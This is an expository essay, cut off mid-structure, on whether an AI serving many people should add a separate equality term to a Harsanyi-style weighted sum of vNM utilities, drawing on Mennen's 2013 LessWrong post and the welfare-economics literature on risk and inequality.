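# Should an AI's utility function contain a separate term for equality once risk aversion is counted?

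## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI that acts for many people needs a rule for weighing their interests. Welfare economists and moral philosophers have argued about such rules for generations, including about whether an outcome is worse because people fare unequally in it, even if the total of what they get is the same. Alex Mennen brought that dispute to the design of AI in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay published on January 5, 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI. He wrote, "Equality is a good thing, but only because we are risk averse."

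Mennen had in mind a "Friendly AI", a hypothetical machine powerful enough to shape humanity's future and built to do so for humanity's good. The CEV in his title stands for coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that such a machine should carry out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Mennen held that the machine must combine everyone's preferences into one utility function, and that the obvious method is to put each person's utilities on some agreed scale and add them up. He expected readers to object that a sum leaves out equality, and replied that people's dislike of risk already shapes the utilities being added. He used a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 to argue that adding a separate term for equality risks building a machine that makes a choice everyone disagrees with. He assumed throughout that the population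 and its preferences were fixed.

The claim contains an explanation of why equality is good and a warning about what happens if a designer counts it separately. Both depend on a technical sense of "utility" that differs a good deal from the everyday one.

### Utility built from gambles

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive numerical utilities from a person's choices among gambles. A gamble assigns probabilities to consequences (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the method with fruit. Someone likes bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. The coconut is assigned a utility of 0 and the banana a utility of 1. She then chooses between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that yields a banana with probability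 p and a coconut otherwise. She takes the gamble if p is close to 1 and the strawberry if p is close to 0. The strawberry's utility is the value of p at which she does not mind which she gets. If that value is 0.8, the strawberry has a utility of 0.8, and the same procedure might give an apple 0.6.

These numbers also work for gambles. Suppose a fair coin decides whether she gets the strawberry or the apple. She is indifferent between a strawberry and an 80 per cent chance of a banana, and between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of one, so she can swap each fruit for its equivalent gamble. She then has a 70 per cent chance of a banana (half of 80 plus half of 60), so the utility of the coin flip is 0.7, the average of 0.8 and 0.6. In general, she prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Utility measured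 this way is called vNM utility, after von Neumann and Morgenstern.

The swap is legitimate only if her preferences satisfy independence, which means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. The theory needs three further axioms: she can rank any two gambles; her rankings do not run in circles; and if one gamble ranks between a better and a worse one, some mixture of those two is better than it and some other mixture is worse. People do not always choose this way, and Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, notes that the theory has drawn empirical and conceptual criticism. A commenter on Mennen's essay made the same complaint. Another replied that the machine would presumably first work out what rational preferences people would have, but then the difficulty lies in working those out.

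The procedure doesn't fix where the scale starts or how large its unit is. If we give the coconut 10 and the banana 30, the strawberry gets 26, the apple 22 and the coin flip between them 24. All her choices stay the same, but the ratio of strawberry to apple changes from 4:3 to 13:11. Comparisons of differences don't change, so the step from apple to strawberry equals the step from strawberry to banana on both scales. The changing ratio is one reason Mennen warned readers that twice as much vNM utility does not mean twice as much goodness.

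It also makes adding utilities across people awkward. One person's choices among gambles don't show how large her unit of utility is compared with anyone else's, so the sum in Mennen's version of the theorem has a weight for each person, and those weights have to come from something other than the gambles. Critics of adding often bring up the "utility monster", an imaginary being that gets so much more utility from resources than everyone else that maximizing the sum would give it nearly everything. Replies in the thread under the essay point out that the designer can multiply the monster's utilities by a small number, or scale everyone's utilities to the same range before adding. Either method solves that problem, but choosing the range is an ethical decision, and one reply concedes that there is no objective way to define an unbiased one.

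Scholars have long disagreed about whether vNM utility measures anything besides preferences among gambles. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in *Expected utility* (2002), warned against confusing vNM utility with the older notion of utility in situations without risk, a notion he thought nearly obsolete. The older notion is close to what this dispute calls well-being, or how well a person's life goes for them.

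### Risk aversion as the bend in a curve

We can replace the fruit with something that comes in amounts, such as money or food, and plot a person's vNM utility against the amount she has. For most people and most goods, the curve flattens as it rises. For example, if u = √x, then 0 units give a utility of 0, 25 units give 5 and 100 units give 10.

A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 100 units gives this person 50 units on average. Its expected utility is half of 0 plus half of 10, which is 5. She also gets a utility of 5 from 25 units for sure, so 25 is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount that is as good for her as the gamble. She would accept 26 units instead of the gamble but turn down 24. Economists define risk aversion as preferring a sure amount to a gamble with the same average, and here it comes entirely from the bend in her utility curve. Her certainty equivalent would be 50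 if the curve were a straight line, and below 25 if it bent more sharply than the square root.

The same bend is also called diminishing marginal utility, because each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. *Utilitarian inequality metrics*, a post on economic inequality, gives the example that an extra $1,000 changes a life much more at an income of $10,000 a year than at $100,000. If utility is the square root of income, the extra $1,000 adds about three times as much utility at the lower income.

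For vNM utility, diminishing marginal utility and risk aversion are the same thing, because the curvature of a person's utility function is inferred only from how they gamble. If "utility" instead means satisfaction or well-being, the two are separate, since somebody could enjoy every additional unit as much as the last and still hate gambling. Much of the argument over Mennen's claim comes from the difference between these two meanings.

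### The same curve for two people

When two people share the goods, each with u = √x, we can score an outcome by adding their utilities. If one gets 100 units and the other nothing, the total is 10 + 0 = 10. If each gets 25, it is 5 + 5 = 10. The two outcomes score the same, although the second contains half as many units. If the 100 units can be split without loss, 50 each gives a total of about 14.1, the highest of any division.

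This calculation is the same as the one for the gamble, except that the two halves now stand for two people instead of two chances. The result is 25 for the same reason, and no one has added a preference for equality. When the calculation is about two people, economists call this number the equally-distributed equivalent, meaning the level that would be as good as the unequal distribution if everyone had it.

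The British economist Tony Atkinson built a measure of inequality on this idea in 1970. Creedy (2021) explains it in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson’s Measure of Inequality*. Inequality is 1 minus the ratio of the equally-distributed equivalent income to the mean income. For the pair with 100 and 0, the equivalent is 25 and the mean is 50, so inequality is 0.5. Multiplying the mean income by one minus inequality gives the equivalent income again, here 50 × 0.5 = 25, which can serve as a score for a whole society. A single parameter sets how sharply the underlying curve bends. Atkinson suggested choosing it by imagining a leaky bucket that carries income from a richer person to a poorer one, and deciding how much could leak before the transfer stopped being worthwhile. If the richer person has twice as much as the poorer, the acceptable loss on each dollar is about 50 cents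 with a parameter of 1, about 29 cents with 0.5 (which corresponds to the square root), and about 13 cents with 0.2.

Atkinson borrowed the form of his function from work on risk. His article appeared in the same journal issue as one by Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz on comparing risks, and Gajdos and Weymark (2012), in *Introduction to inequality and risk*, date the close connection between research on inequality and research on risk from that issue. *On measuring welfare 'behind a veil of ignorance'* (2012) compares the tension between average income and inequality with the tension between a lottery's expected value and its risk, and notes that Harsanyi had seen the link fifteen years before that issue.

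The bend has a different source in each case, though. In Atkinson's measure, it expresses the value judgement of an independent judge who looks at incomes from outside, and Creedy stresses that the function does not refer to individuals' welfare or to any sum of their utilities. In Mennen's argument, the bend comes from how the people themselves gamble. Two planners could use the same formula, √x, one because the people she serves dislike risk that much and the other because he dislikes income gaps that much. They would rank every distribution of income the same way, so we could not tell from their rankings alone whose reason is right.

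### What makes an equality term separate

Both planners use a social welfare function. Abram Bergson used the phrase broadly, as Harsanyi reports at the start of *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), to mean any mathematical function of economic and social variables, whose form each person chooses according to their own ethical judgements. Mennen's claim concerns a narrower kind, which takes everyone's vNM utilities and returns one score for the whole outcome. The simplest example is a weighted sum.

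An equality term is any part of the score, beyond the weighted sum of utilities, that lowers the score when utilities are unequal. Suppose one outcome gives two people utilities of 10 and 0, and another gives each of them 4. With equal weights, the first scores 10 and the second 8. If we subtract half the gap between the two people from each total, the first drops to 5 and the second stays at 8, so the second now ranks higher. But if a fair coin decided who got the 10, each person's expected utility would be 5, and both would prefer the coin flip to a sure 4. Both would then disagree with a score that favors the sure 4, which is how the unanimous disagreement in Mennen's warning arises.

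An equality term does not have to be a subtraction. A planner who takes the square root of each person's utility before adding has also included one, because she adds curvature beyond what each person's utility already has. In the earlier example of 100 units and two people with u = √x, she would consider giving all 100 to one person only as good as giving each person 6.25. Yet either person would want at least 25 for sure in exchange for an even chance of the 100. The planner is therefore more averse to inequality between people than either of them is to risk. Mennen objects to the curvature she adds, but not to the curvature in each person's own utility.

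### Equality of what

People who argue about "equality" may mean equality of resources, vNM utility or well-being, and a view about one doesn't commit anyone to a view about the others.

The parties mostly agree about resources. If everyone has the same utility curve and it flattens as they get more, moving goods from the rich to the poor raises total utility until shares are equal, as long as not too much is lost in the transfer. Mennen can accept all of this, but it holds only while the curves are alike. Suppose two people share 100 units and, on a scale that everyone accepts for comparing them, one gets twice as much utility as the other from any given amount (2√x against √x). Total utility is then highest when that person has 80 units and the other has 20, which gives them utilities of roughly 17.9 and 4.5. The person who was already better at turning goods into utility ends up with more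 of both. Someone who wants an equality term would object to this result, while someone who cares only about the total would not.

A person's vNM utility may not rise in proportion to their well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare an outcome in which two people each have 5 units of well-being with one in which one person has 10 and the other none. If utility is a linear function of well-being, the two outcomes have the same total utility. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has the higher total, about 4.5 against 3.2, and adding up utilities amounts to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A person with square-root utility is risk-averse about well-being itself and would turn down a gamble with even odds of doubling it or wiping it out. So an AI that adds up vNM utilities, with no separate term for equality, could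 still prefer an even spread of well-being. Mennen partly allows for this when he says that intuitions about distributing goodness may mislead when applied to utility.

The disagreement is about utility and well-being, and it involves three questions. Does risk aversion explain why equality is good? Does equality have further value that risk aversion leaves out? Given the answers, what should the objective of an AI that serves many people contain?

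## The unanimity argument against an equality term

If its premises hold, Harsanyi's theorem implies that any separate equality term, however mild or clever, would sometimes make the machine choose against everyone's preferences. The problem therefore extends beyond the choice between a coin flip for 10 and a sure 4 each, and beyond a penalty of half the gap between two people. Harsanyi proved the theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, quotes his later remark that its philosophical assumptions are "almost trivial".

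### The theorem

Take a fixed group of people and a set of gambles whose outcomes concern the whole group. A planner, who may be a person, an institution or a machine, has to rank these gambles. The premises are:

- Each person's preferences among the gambles fit expected utility, so each person has a vNM utility function.
- The planner's ranking of the gambles fits expected utility too.
- The planner respects *ex ante Pareto*: if every person prefers one gamble to another, the first is socially better.

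"Ex ante" means that the last premise concerns what people want before they know how a gamble will turn out. Harsanyi's 1955 proof used a version called Pareto indifference, which requires the planner to be indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Economists usually accept both versions.

The conclusion, as Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state it, is that the planner's utility for any gamble p has the form

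W(p) = a₁u₁(p) + a₂u₂(p) + … + aₙuₙ(p) + b

Here u₁(p) is the first person's expected utility from the gamble, and so on for the others. The a's are fixed weights, and b is a constant that never affects a choice. According to Bench-Capon (2018), Harsanyi defined a person's weight as the value of W when that person has a utility of 1 and everyone else has 0.

The planner therefore needs to know only each person's expected utility to rank gambles. The formula has no term for differences between people's utilities.

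### A proof with two people and some fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk extend their fruit example to prove the theorem for two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas most and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, and Bob's for a strawberry is 0.8. We want to know how good it is socially if Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

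We also set the endpoints of the social scale, giving a utility of 1 to bananas for both and 0 to coconuts for both. The social utility of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" is then the number x for which this outcome is exactly as good as a gamble with probability x of bananas for both and probability 1 − x of coconuts for both.

Now compare two ways of using a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
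| Joint gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Split gamble | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both gambles, Ann is equally likely to get an apple or a coconut, and Bob is equally likely to get a strawberry or a coconut. Neither has a reason to care which gamble the planner chooses, so by Pareto indifference the gambles are equally good.

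The remaining steps assign social utilities to the outcomes in the table. Let w be the social utility of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and let v be the social utility of giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. For Ann, an apple is as good as a 60 per cent chance of a banana and a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he doesn't care which of these Ann gets. So "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" is as good as a 60 per cent chance of the outcome worth w, with coconuts for both otherwise, which gives it a social utility of 0.6w. By the same reasoning, "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" has a social utility of 0.8v.

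The planner's ranking fits expected utility, so we can average over the two sides of the coin. The joint gamble is worth half of x, because coconuts for both are worth 0. The split gamble is worth half of 0.6w plus half of 0.8v. The two gambles are equally good, and therefore

x = 0.6w + 0.8v

This is Ann's utility times one weight plus Bob's utility times another. If the planner treats the two alike, each weight is 0.5 and x is 0.7. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take the same steps with variables in place of 0.6 and 0.8, so the argument doesn't depend on those values. They note that it also extends to larger groups.

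The argument rules out a separate equality term by treating the joint and split gambles as equally good. In the joint gamble, Ann and Bob either both get a fruit they like or both get a coconut. In the split gamble, exactly one of them gets a coconut. Someone who thinks inequality makes an outcome worse has a reason to prefer the joint gamble, but ex ante Pareto forbids the planner to act on it because each person's chances are the same in both gambles.

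If we replace the apple and the strawberry with bananas, the joint gamble is worth half of 1 and the split gamble is worth half of w plus half of v, so the weights w and v must add up to 1. A planner who wanted to mark down unequal outcomes couldn't, for example, set both at 0.4. Some critics therefore reject ex ante Pareto, while others reject independence, on which the averaging relies.

The proof also assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob, since otherwise some of the outcomes in the table might not be available. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind but didn't state it until 1992, and they credit Michael Resnik with noticing the omission in 1983. They think the assumption is harmless because ethical theory can consider merely possible situations. The original theorem can also be proved without it, but those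 proofs require some linear algebra, and the weights may not be unique.

### Mennen's axioms

Mennen changed the premises slightly in *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. His axiom 1 is that every person and the machine are rational in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, meaning their preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Axiom 2 is that the machine prefers A to B whenever every person does. Axiom 3 is that there is at least one pair of options in which every person prefers the same one.

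So he replaced Harsanyi's assumption about cases where everyone is indifferent, known as Pareto indifference, with one about unanimous preferences. *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle* (1993) had already analyzed a replacement of this kind. The change makes the argument harder to resist, because a machine that prefers B when everyone prefers A is much harder to defend than one that has a preference where everyone else is indifferent.

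Mennen then showed that his axioms imply Harsanyi's. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B. By axiom 3, there are options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Consider two lotteries:

- one gives C with a small probability p, and A otherwise;
- the other gives D with the same probability p, and B otherwise.

Everyone prefers the lottery with C and A to the one with D and B, since A and B are equally good to them and C is better than D. By axiom 2 the machine must prefer it too, however small p is. But if the machine ranked B above A by any fixed amount, that amount would outweigh its preference for C over D when p was small enough. For example, if it ranks B above A by 1 unit and C above D by 5, then at p = 0.1 the lottery with C and A gains 0.5 units from C and loses 0.9 from A, so the machine chooses the other lottery, against everyone's preference. It therefore cannot rank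 B above A. Pairing C with B and D with A shows in the same way that it cannot rank A above B, so it must be indifferent between them.

Mennen conceded that the machine could use a preference of its own to break ties without harming anyone. A tie-breaker would never make the machine forgo even a slight gain for the people. But if the preference made a difference in the machine's utility function, the machine would forgo any gain too small to outweigh that difference.

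Mennen thought that axiom 1 was widely agreed to be necessary for rationality, and that there was something ridiculous about a group not preferring what all its members prefer. Axiom 3 fails only if people never agree about anything. If two people want exactly opposite things, for example, there is no unanimous preference for the machine to violate, so any utility function passes the test. He considered such complete disagreement very unlikely in practice, since even terrorists care about something besides thwarting their enemies.

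One commenter believed he had found a counterexample. He gave three people utilities for four outcomes and proposed a social utility that he took not to be a weighted sum of theirs:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposed social utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The proposed function is a weighted sum, Alice's utility plus Bob's minus Charlie's, so Charlie's utility has a negative weight. The three people agree about only one pair of these outcomes. They all prefer outcome 4 to outcome 1, and the function also ranks outcome 4 higher. However, a coin flip between outcomes 2 and 3 gives Alice and Bob an expected utility of 0.5 each and Charlie an expected utility of 1, so all three prefer it to outcome 1. The function gives both the coin flip and outcome 1 a value of 0. The commenter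 replied that he had taken "choice" to mean a sure outcome, and that axiom 2 was much stronger once it covered gambles too.

His misreading of "choice" matters because the theorem's conclusion depends mostly on respecting unanimous preferences among gambles. Respecting unanimous preferences among sure outcomes is a weak requirement that many social welfare functions meet, including some with an equality term.

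### The equality term in numbers

We can now return to the two-person example and let the size of the equality term vary. Let

W = u₁ + u₂ − k|u₁ − u₂|

where k sets how heavily the planner penalizes the gap. Whichever way the coin lands, the total and the gap are both 10, so the coin scores 10 − 10k. The sure 4 each leaves no gap and scores 8 whatever k is.

| | Coin flip for 10 | Sure 4 each |
|---|---|---|
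| Each person's expected utility | 5 | 4 |
| Plain sum, u₁ + u₂ | 10 | 8 |
| Sum minus half the gap (k = 0.5) | 5 | 8 |
| Sum of square roots, √u₁ + √u₂ | 3.16 | 4 |

The planner with k = 0.5 overrules both people, and so would any planner with k above 0.2, the value at which the coin's score falls to 8.

Keeping k below 0.2 changes which sure amounts cause the conflict but doesn't remove it. At k = 0.1, the coin scores 9 and beats the sure 4. But a sure 4.8 for each person scores 9.6, so the planner takes it even though both people still prefer the coin. She turns down the coin for any sure amount above 5 − 5k, while both people prefer the coin to any sure amount below 5. For every positive k, she therefore goes against their shared preference when the sure amount is between 5 − 5k and 5.

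The planner who adds square roots also disagrees with the two people. She prefers any sure amount above 2.5 to the coin, so they disagree about sure amounts between 2.5 and 5. Any other curve that flattens as it rises will lead to some disagreement of this kind, because its value at 5 is higher than the average of its values at 0 and 10, and its value slightly below 5 is still higher than that average.

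As long as k is below 1, the planner never goes against a unanimous preference between two sure outcomes, because making one person better off at nobody's expense always raises W, even if that person was already ahead. The planner who adds square roots never does so either. A designer who tested either rule only on sure outcomes would therefore miss the problem.

Suppose that in the joint gamble both people get 10 on heads and nothing on tails, while in the split gamble the coin flip decides which person gets 10 and which gets nothing. Each person has an expected utility of 5 in either gamble, but at k = 0.5 the joint gamble scores 10 and the split gamble 5. If the prize in the split gamble rises to 12, both people prefer it, because each now expects 6. The planner still prefers the joint gamble, because the split gamble scores only 6. The prize would have to reach 20 for her to consider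 the two equally good.

These scores assume that the planner's ranking fits expected utility, which is why we calculated W for each side of the coin and then averaged. She could avoid the clash by applying the formula to people's expected utilities instead. The coin gives each person an expected utility of 5, so there would be no gap and the coin would score 10, but her ranking would then violate the independence axiom of expected utility.

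A comment under Mennen's essay suggested that giving up expected utility can also leave everyone worse off. In its example, a machine follows maximin, judging each option by the expected utility of whoever does worst. Outcome A gives two people utilities of 0 and 4, B gives them 1 and 1, and C gives them 4 and 0. The machine is equally likely to face a choice between A and B or a choice between B and C. Maximin chooses B either way, so each person can expect a utility of 1. A machine that adds utilities would choose A over B and C over B, so each person could expect 2. Before they know which choice will come up, both people would prefer the machine that adds utilities.

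The example is an objection to a maximin machine that makes each choice as it arises. If the machine could commit to a plan in advance, maximin would also recommend A in the one case and C in the other. The reply's author was "pretty sure" that the example was an instance of a general result, but did not prove one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The premises don't determine the size of the weights, so a planner could give the first person a weight of 0.3 and the second a weight of 0.7. Utilities of 10 and 0 would then score 3, and utilities of 4 and 4 would score 4, so this planner ranks the equal outcome higher. But if the second person gets the 10 instead, the score is 7. With any two weights that add up to 1, the scores of the two unequal outcomes average 5, so at least one of them is higher than the equal outcome's 4. A planner can therefore use weights to favor a particular person,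 but not to favor equality regardless of who is ahead.

Harsanyi's original premises don't fix the signs of the weights either. A planner with W = u₁ − u₂ is indifferent whenever both people are, so she satisfies Pareto indifference even though she counts the second person's gain as a loss. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, gives the conditions that exclude her. If the planner must rank one gamble at least as high as another whenever every person does, no weight needs to be negative. If she must also rank it strictly higher whenever at least one of those people strictly prefers it, all the weights can be positive.

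Mennen believed that his own axioms did not quite settle the signs of the weights. To get non-negative weights, he also assumed that people's utility functions are linearly independent, meaning that no one's is a combination of other people's. We can then find a pair of options that everyone ranks the same way, by a wide margin for one chosen person and by almost nothing for the rest. The machine must rank the pair the same way, so the chosen person's weight cannot be negative.

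The theorem excludes an equality term, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone counts, because a person's weight can still be zero. A machine that obeys one person and ignores everyone else satisfies Mennen's axioms, since that person shares any preference that everyone holds. When a commenter raised this, the reply granted that a weighted sum "is not a strong enough requirement to rule out all bad aggregations."

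A planner who knows the social ranking may still be unable to infer the weights from it. If Ann and Bob have identical utilities, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same ranking as 0.5 and 0.5. According to Pivato, the weights are unique, apart from a common scaling factor, if each person cares about some choice that leaves everyone else indifferent.

d'Aspremont and Mongin, in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, note that the theorem usually concerns a single profile, meaning one list of utility functions for one group of people. With a different profile, the weights could be different. The economist Amartya Sen objected that an argument for utilitarianism should derive weights that do not depend on the utility functions it adds up, and in particular should make them all equal. Mongin answered part of this objection in 1994. He required the social ranking of two options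 to depend only on people's utilities for those two options, and derived a single set of weights that applies to every profile. To make the weights equal, he still needed a separate condition of symmetry between people.

Someone must also decide whose utilities go into the sum, since the theorem applies equally well to any fixed population. Mennen stated his assumption of a fixed population only after a commenter pointed out that it was implicit. If the machine served whoever happened to be alive, people would have an incentive to create others who shared their values, and to kill or alter those who didn't. One reply proposed counting everyone alive at the "singularity", when machine intelligence takes off. Another objected that this would reward people for killing their opponents beforehand, and the discussion moved on to counting everyone alive on the day of the comment.

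The unanimity argument is weaker when people's preferences do not fit expected utility, since there may then be no vNM utilities to add. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, partly relaxed this premise by allowing for people who cannot rank every pair of gambles. Each person then has a set of utility functions instead of one, and society has a set of aggregation rules that are utilitarian in a generalized sense. People who violate independence are a harder case. If the machine first replaces their preferences with more rational ones, as Mennen's defenders suggested, the theorem applies to the replacements. Mennen's warning would then be about a choice that idealized versions of people unanimously reject, while the actual people might be divided or even agree with the machine's choice.

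Finally, the theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. This is reasonable for roulette but not for a horse race, where people make their own estimates. Mongin proved in 1995 that the theorem fails when those estimates differ. With two possible states of the world, the planner's expected utility is a sum of two terms, one for each state. A weighted sum of two people's expected utilities has four terms, one for each person in each state. If both people share the same probabilities, the four terms combine into two. Mongin and Pivato explain that if the two people differ in both their probabilities and their utilities, no planner can follow expected utility theory and also fully respect ex ante Pareto.

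Unanimity may be less persuasive in such cases anyway. People can agree on a gamble only because their differences in belief happen to offset their differences in desire, which *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (2022) calls "spurious unanimity", following Mongin. A commenter in Mennen's thread proposed that axiom 2 refer to what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the machine did. This restores a common set of probabilities, but another commenter doubted that an "accurate" probability means much outside cases such as dice.

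### Does one possible bad choice settle the matter?

A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* accepted that an equality term can lead to a choice that everyone opposes, but denied that this was decisive. He asked how likely such a choice was and how bad it would be. Adding up utilities also has unwelcome results, and he saw no reason why only supporters of an equality term should have to give up their rule.

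The theorem doesn't show how large the loss he asked about could be, but the two-person example gives some idea. The planner will accept a sure amount as low as 5 − 5k in place of a coin flip worth 5 to each person. Measured on this scale, the two could lose up to half of their expected utility at k = 0.5, but at most 1 per cent at k = 0.01. A small equality term can still produce a choice that everyone opposes, but in this example nobody loses much.

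Mennen replied that we could not assume the machine would never face such a choice. If it violated axiom 2, its designers would be tempted to add a rule that it must choose any option that is best in expectation for everyone who matters morally. He found it hard to deny that this rule would improve the machine, even though it would make the machine irrational by violating axiom 1. He therefore thought the original machine must be pretty bad, since it was worse than an irrational one.

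The two-person example shows the problem with the special rule. With k = 0.5, the machine chooses the coin flip over a sure 4 each because both people prefer it. But it ranks 4 each above either result of the flip, since 4 each scores 8 and either result scores 5, and the special rule no longer applies once one person has won. If the machine could still exchange the result for 4 each after the coin landed, it would, and both people would end up with the option they had rejected. To give them the gamble they wanted, it would have to commit in advance to leaving the result alone.

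This makes the special rule unattractive, but it doesn't show that the original machine was worse than an irrational one. Someone who values equality could reject the special rule and accept that the machine will sometimes overrule everyone.

Mennen also replied that weighted sums have no failure "comparably convincing" to a unanimous objection. The commenter offered the utility monster as a candidate and thought there was no data either way. Mennen answered that the monster was not a failure. The two-person example provides a less exotic candidate if the coin is removed, so that everybody knows in advance who will get 10 and who will get nothing. A machine that adds utilities with equal weights still ranks this above 4 each. Only the person who gets nothing objects, so ex ante Pareto has no bearing on the choice.

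## How much of equality's value risk aversion explains

Mennen's warning is about gambles, but his explanation of why equality is good also applies where nothing is uncertain. If equality is good only because people are averse to risk, a planner who maximizes the sum of their vNM utilities already gives it all the weight it deserves. The explanation could fail in theory, if maximizing that sum leads to unequal shares where equality seems valuable, or in experiments, if people dislike inequality that adds nothing to the risk anyone faces.

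### Equal weights and unequal shares

A planner who maximizes total utility gives equal shares to people with the same weight and the same utility curve, if that curve flattens as their shares grow. But if one person gets 2√x utility from x units and the other gets √x, the planner splits 100 units into 80 and 20. An extra unit adds about 1/√x to the first person's utility and 1/(2√x) to the second's, where x is the amount each already has, so the gains are equal when the first person has four times as much. Total utility is then about 22.4, compared with 21.2 for an equal split.

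In the 1970s, Amartya Sen objected to maximizing total utility with the example of a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as someone who enjoys life easily. Maximizing the total gives the disabled person the smaller income, so he has fewer dollars and also gets less out of each one. Sen proposed instead that someone who would be worse off at every level of income should receive more of it.

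These two people are equally risk averse. The curves 2√x and √x describe the same choices among gambles, and both people would swap a coin flip between 0 and 100 units for a sure 25. The unequal split comes from the scale on which the planner compares their utilities. If she instead gave each person a utility of 0 for nothing and 1 for 100 units, both curves would become √x/10 and she would divide the goods equally. Someone who shares Mennen's view can therefore avoid Sen's result by picking a different scale. But the equal shares then come from the choice of scale, which people's choices among gambles don't determine.

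Rescaling works less well when people have different attitudes to risk. Suppose that, on the same scale from 0 to 1, one person is risk-averse and gets utility √x/10 from x units, while the other is risk-neutral and gets x/100. An additional unit adds more utility for the risk-averse person until he has 25 units, and less after that. With 20 units to share, the planner gives him all of them, and with 100 units she gives him 25 and the other person 75.

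Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, find this sort of reversal odd because they think greater risk aversion should change a person's priority more systematically. They propose giving everyone's utility curve the same height and slope at the poverty line. If everyone is risk-averse, anybody below the line gains more from an extra unit than anybody above it, so a small transfer from someone above the line to someone below it always raises total utility. When there isn't enough to bring everyone up to the line, the best allocation puts nobody above it. The more risk-averse have priority among people below the line, and the less risk-averse have priority among people above it.

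This planner still adds vNM utilities and respects ex ante Pareto, so Mennen's warning doesn't apply to her. She has no separate equality term, but she favors the poor because her weights include a judgement about fairness, namely that people's gains should count equally at a poverty line somebody chose.

### Tying equality to how people gamble

The Pigou-Dalton principle holds that moving resources from a richer person to a poorer one, without reversing their positions, is an improvement. In *Fair management of social risk*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2016) point out that Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities generally violates this principle when people have different attitudes to risk. If two people have equal shares but one would gain more weighted utility from an extra unit, a small inequality in that person's favor scores higher than equality.

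The principle does hold if everyone has the same concave curve and the same weight. But then people's aversion to risk determines how averse the planner is to inequality, and Fleurbaey and Zuber do not find that appealing either. Suppose there are two pairs of people, and in each pair one person has 100 units and the other has nothing. In the first pair, both people have u = √x, so a planner who adds their utilities considers their situation as good as 25 each. In the second, both are neutral about risk, so she considers their situation as good as 50 each. She sees no loss from inequality in the second pair, even though the person with nothing is as destitute there as in the first.

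A defender of the sum can answer that the risk-neutral pair's gambling shows that the hundredth unit matters to them as much as the first. On that view, nothing is lost when one of them has everything. This answer relies on the assumption that vNM utility tracks how well people's lives go, which Fleurbaey and Zuber call controversial and do not make.

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, shows how hard it is to loosen the tie between risk and inequality while keeping the rest of Harsanyi's framework. He keeps Harsanyi's premises and adds the seemingly harmless requirement that if every person becomes more risk-averse, society should too. Under these conditions, as long as people's rankings of sure outcomes don't change, society's ranking of gambles must always match the same person's ranking.

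The conflict arises because Hayashi, following standard usage, compares the risk aversion of two rankings only if they agree about sure outcomes. His new requirement therefore implies that society's ranking of sure outcomes can't change when people merely become more risk averse. But ex ante Pareto makes society's utility a weighted sum of individual utilities, and that sum's ranking of sure outcomes does change when greater risk aversion makes the individual utility curves bend more. Both requirements can hold only if one person has all the weight.

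Hayashi illustrates the conflict with two people who are first risk-neutral and then become risk-averse. In our numerical version of his example, society must choose between a sure outcome of 100 units for one person and none for the other, and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of 40 units each and a 10 per cent chance of nothing for either. When both people are risk-neutral, total expected utility is 100 for the sure outcome and 72 for the gamble. When both have u = √x, it is 10 for the sure outcome and about 11.4 for the gamble. Society now takes the gamble because the change that made both people more risk-averse also made society more averse to inequality.

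Hayashi concludes that we must either let people's attitudes to risk affect how we judge sure outcomes, or stop treating those attitudes as a matter of taste that society has to respect. Mennen in effect chooses the first option and lets risk attitudes count everywhere. Hayashi's result shows that anyone who accepts expected utility and ex ante Pareto can't measure a society's aversion to risk separately from its aversion to inequality, but it doesn't refute Mennen's position.

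### Small gaps and large ones

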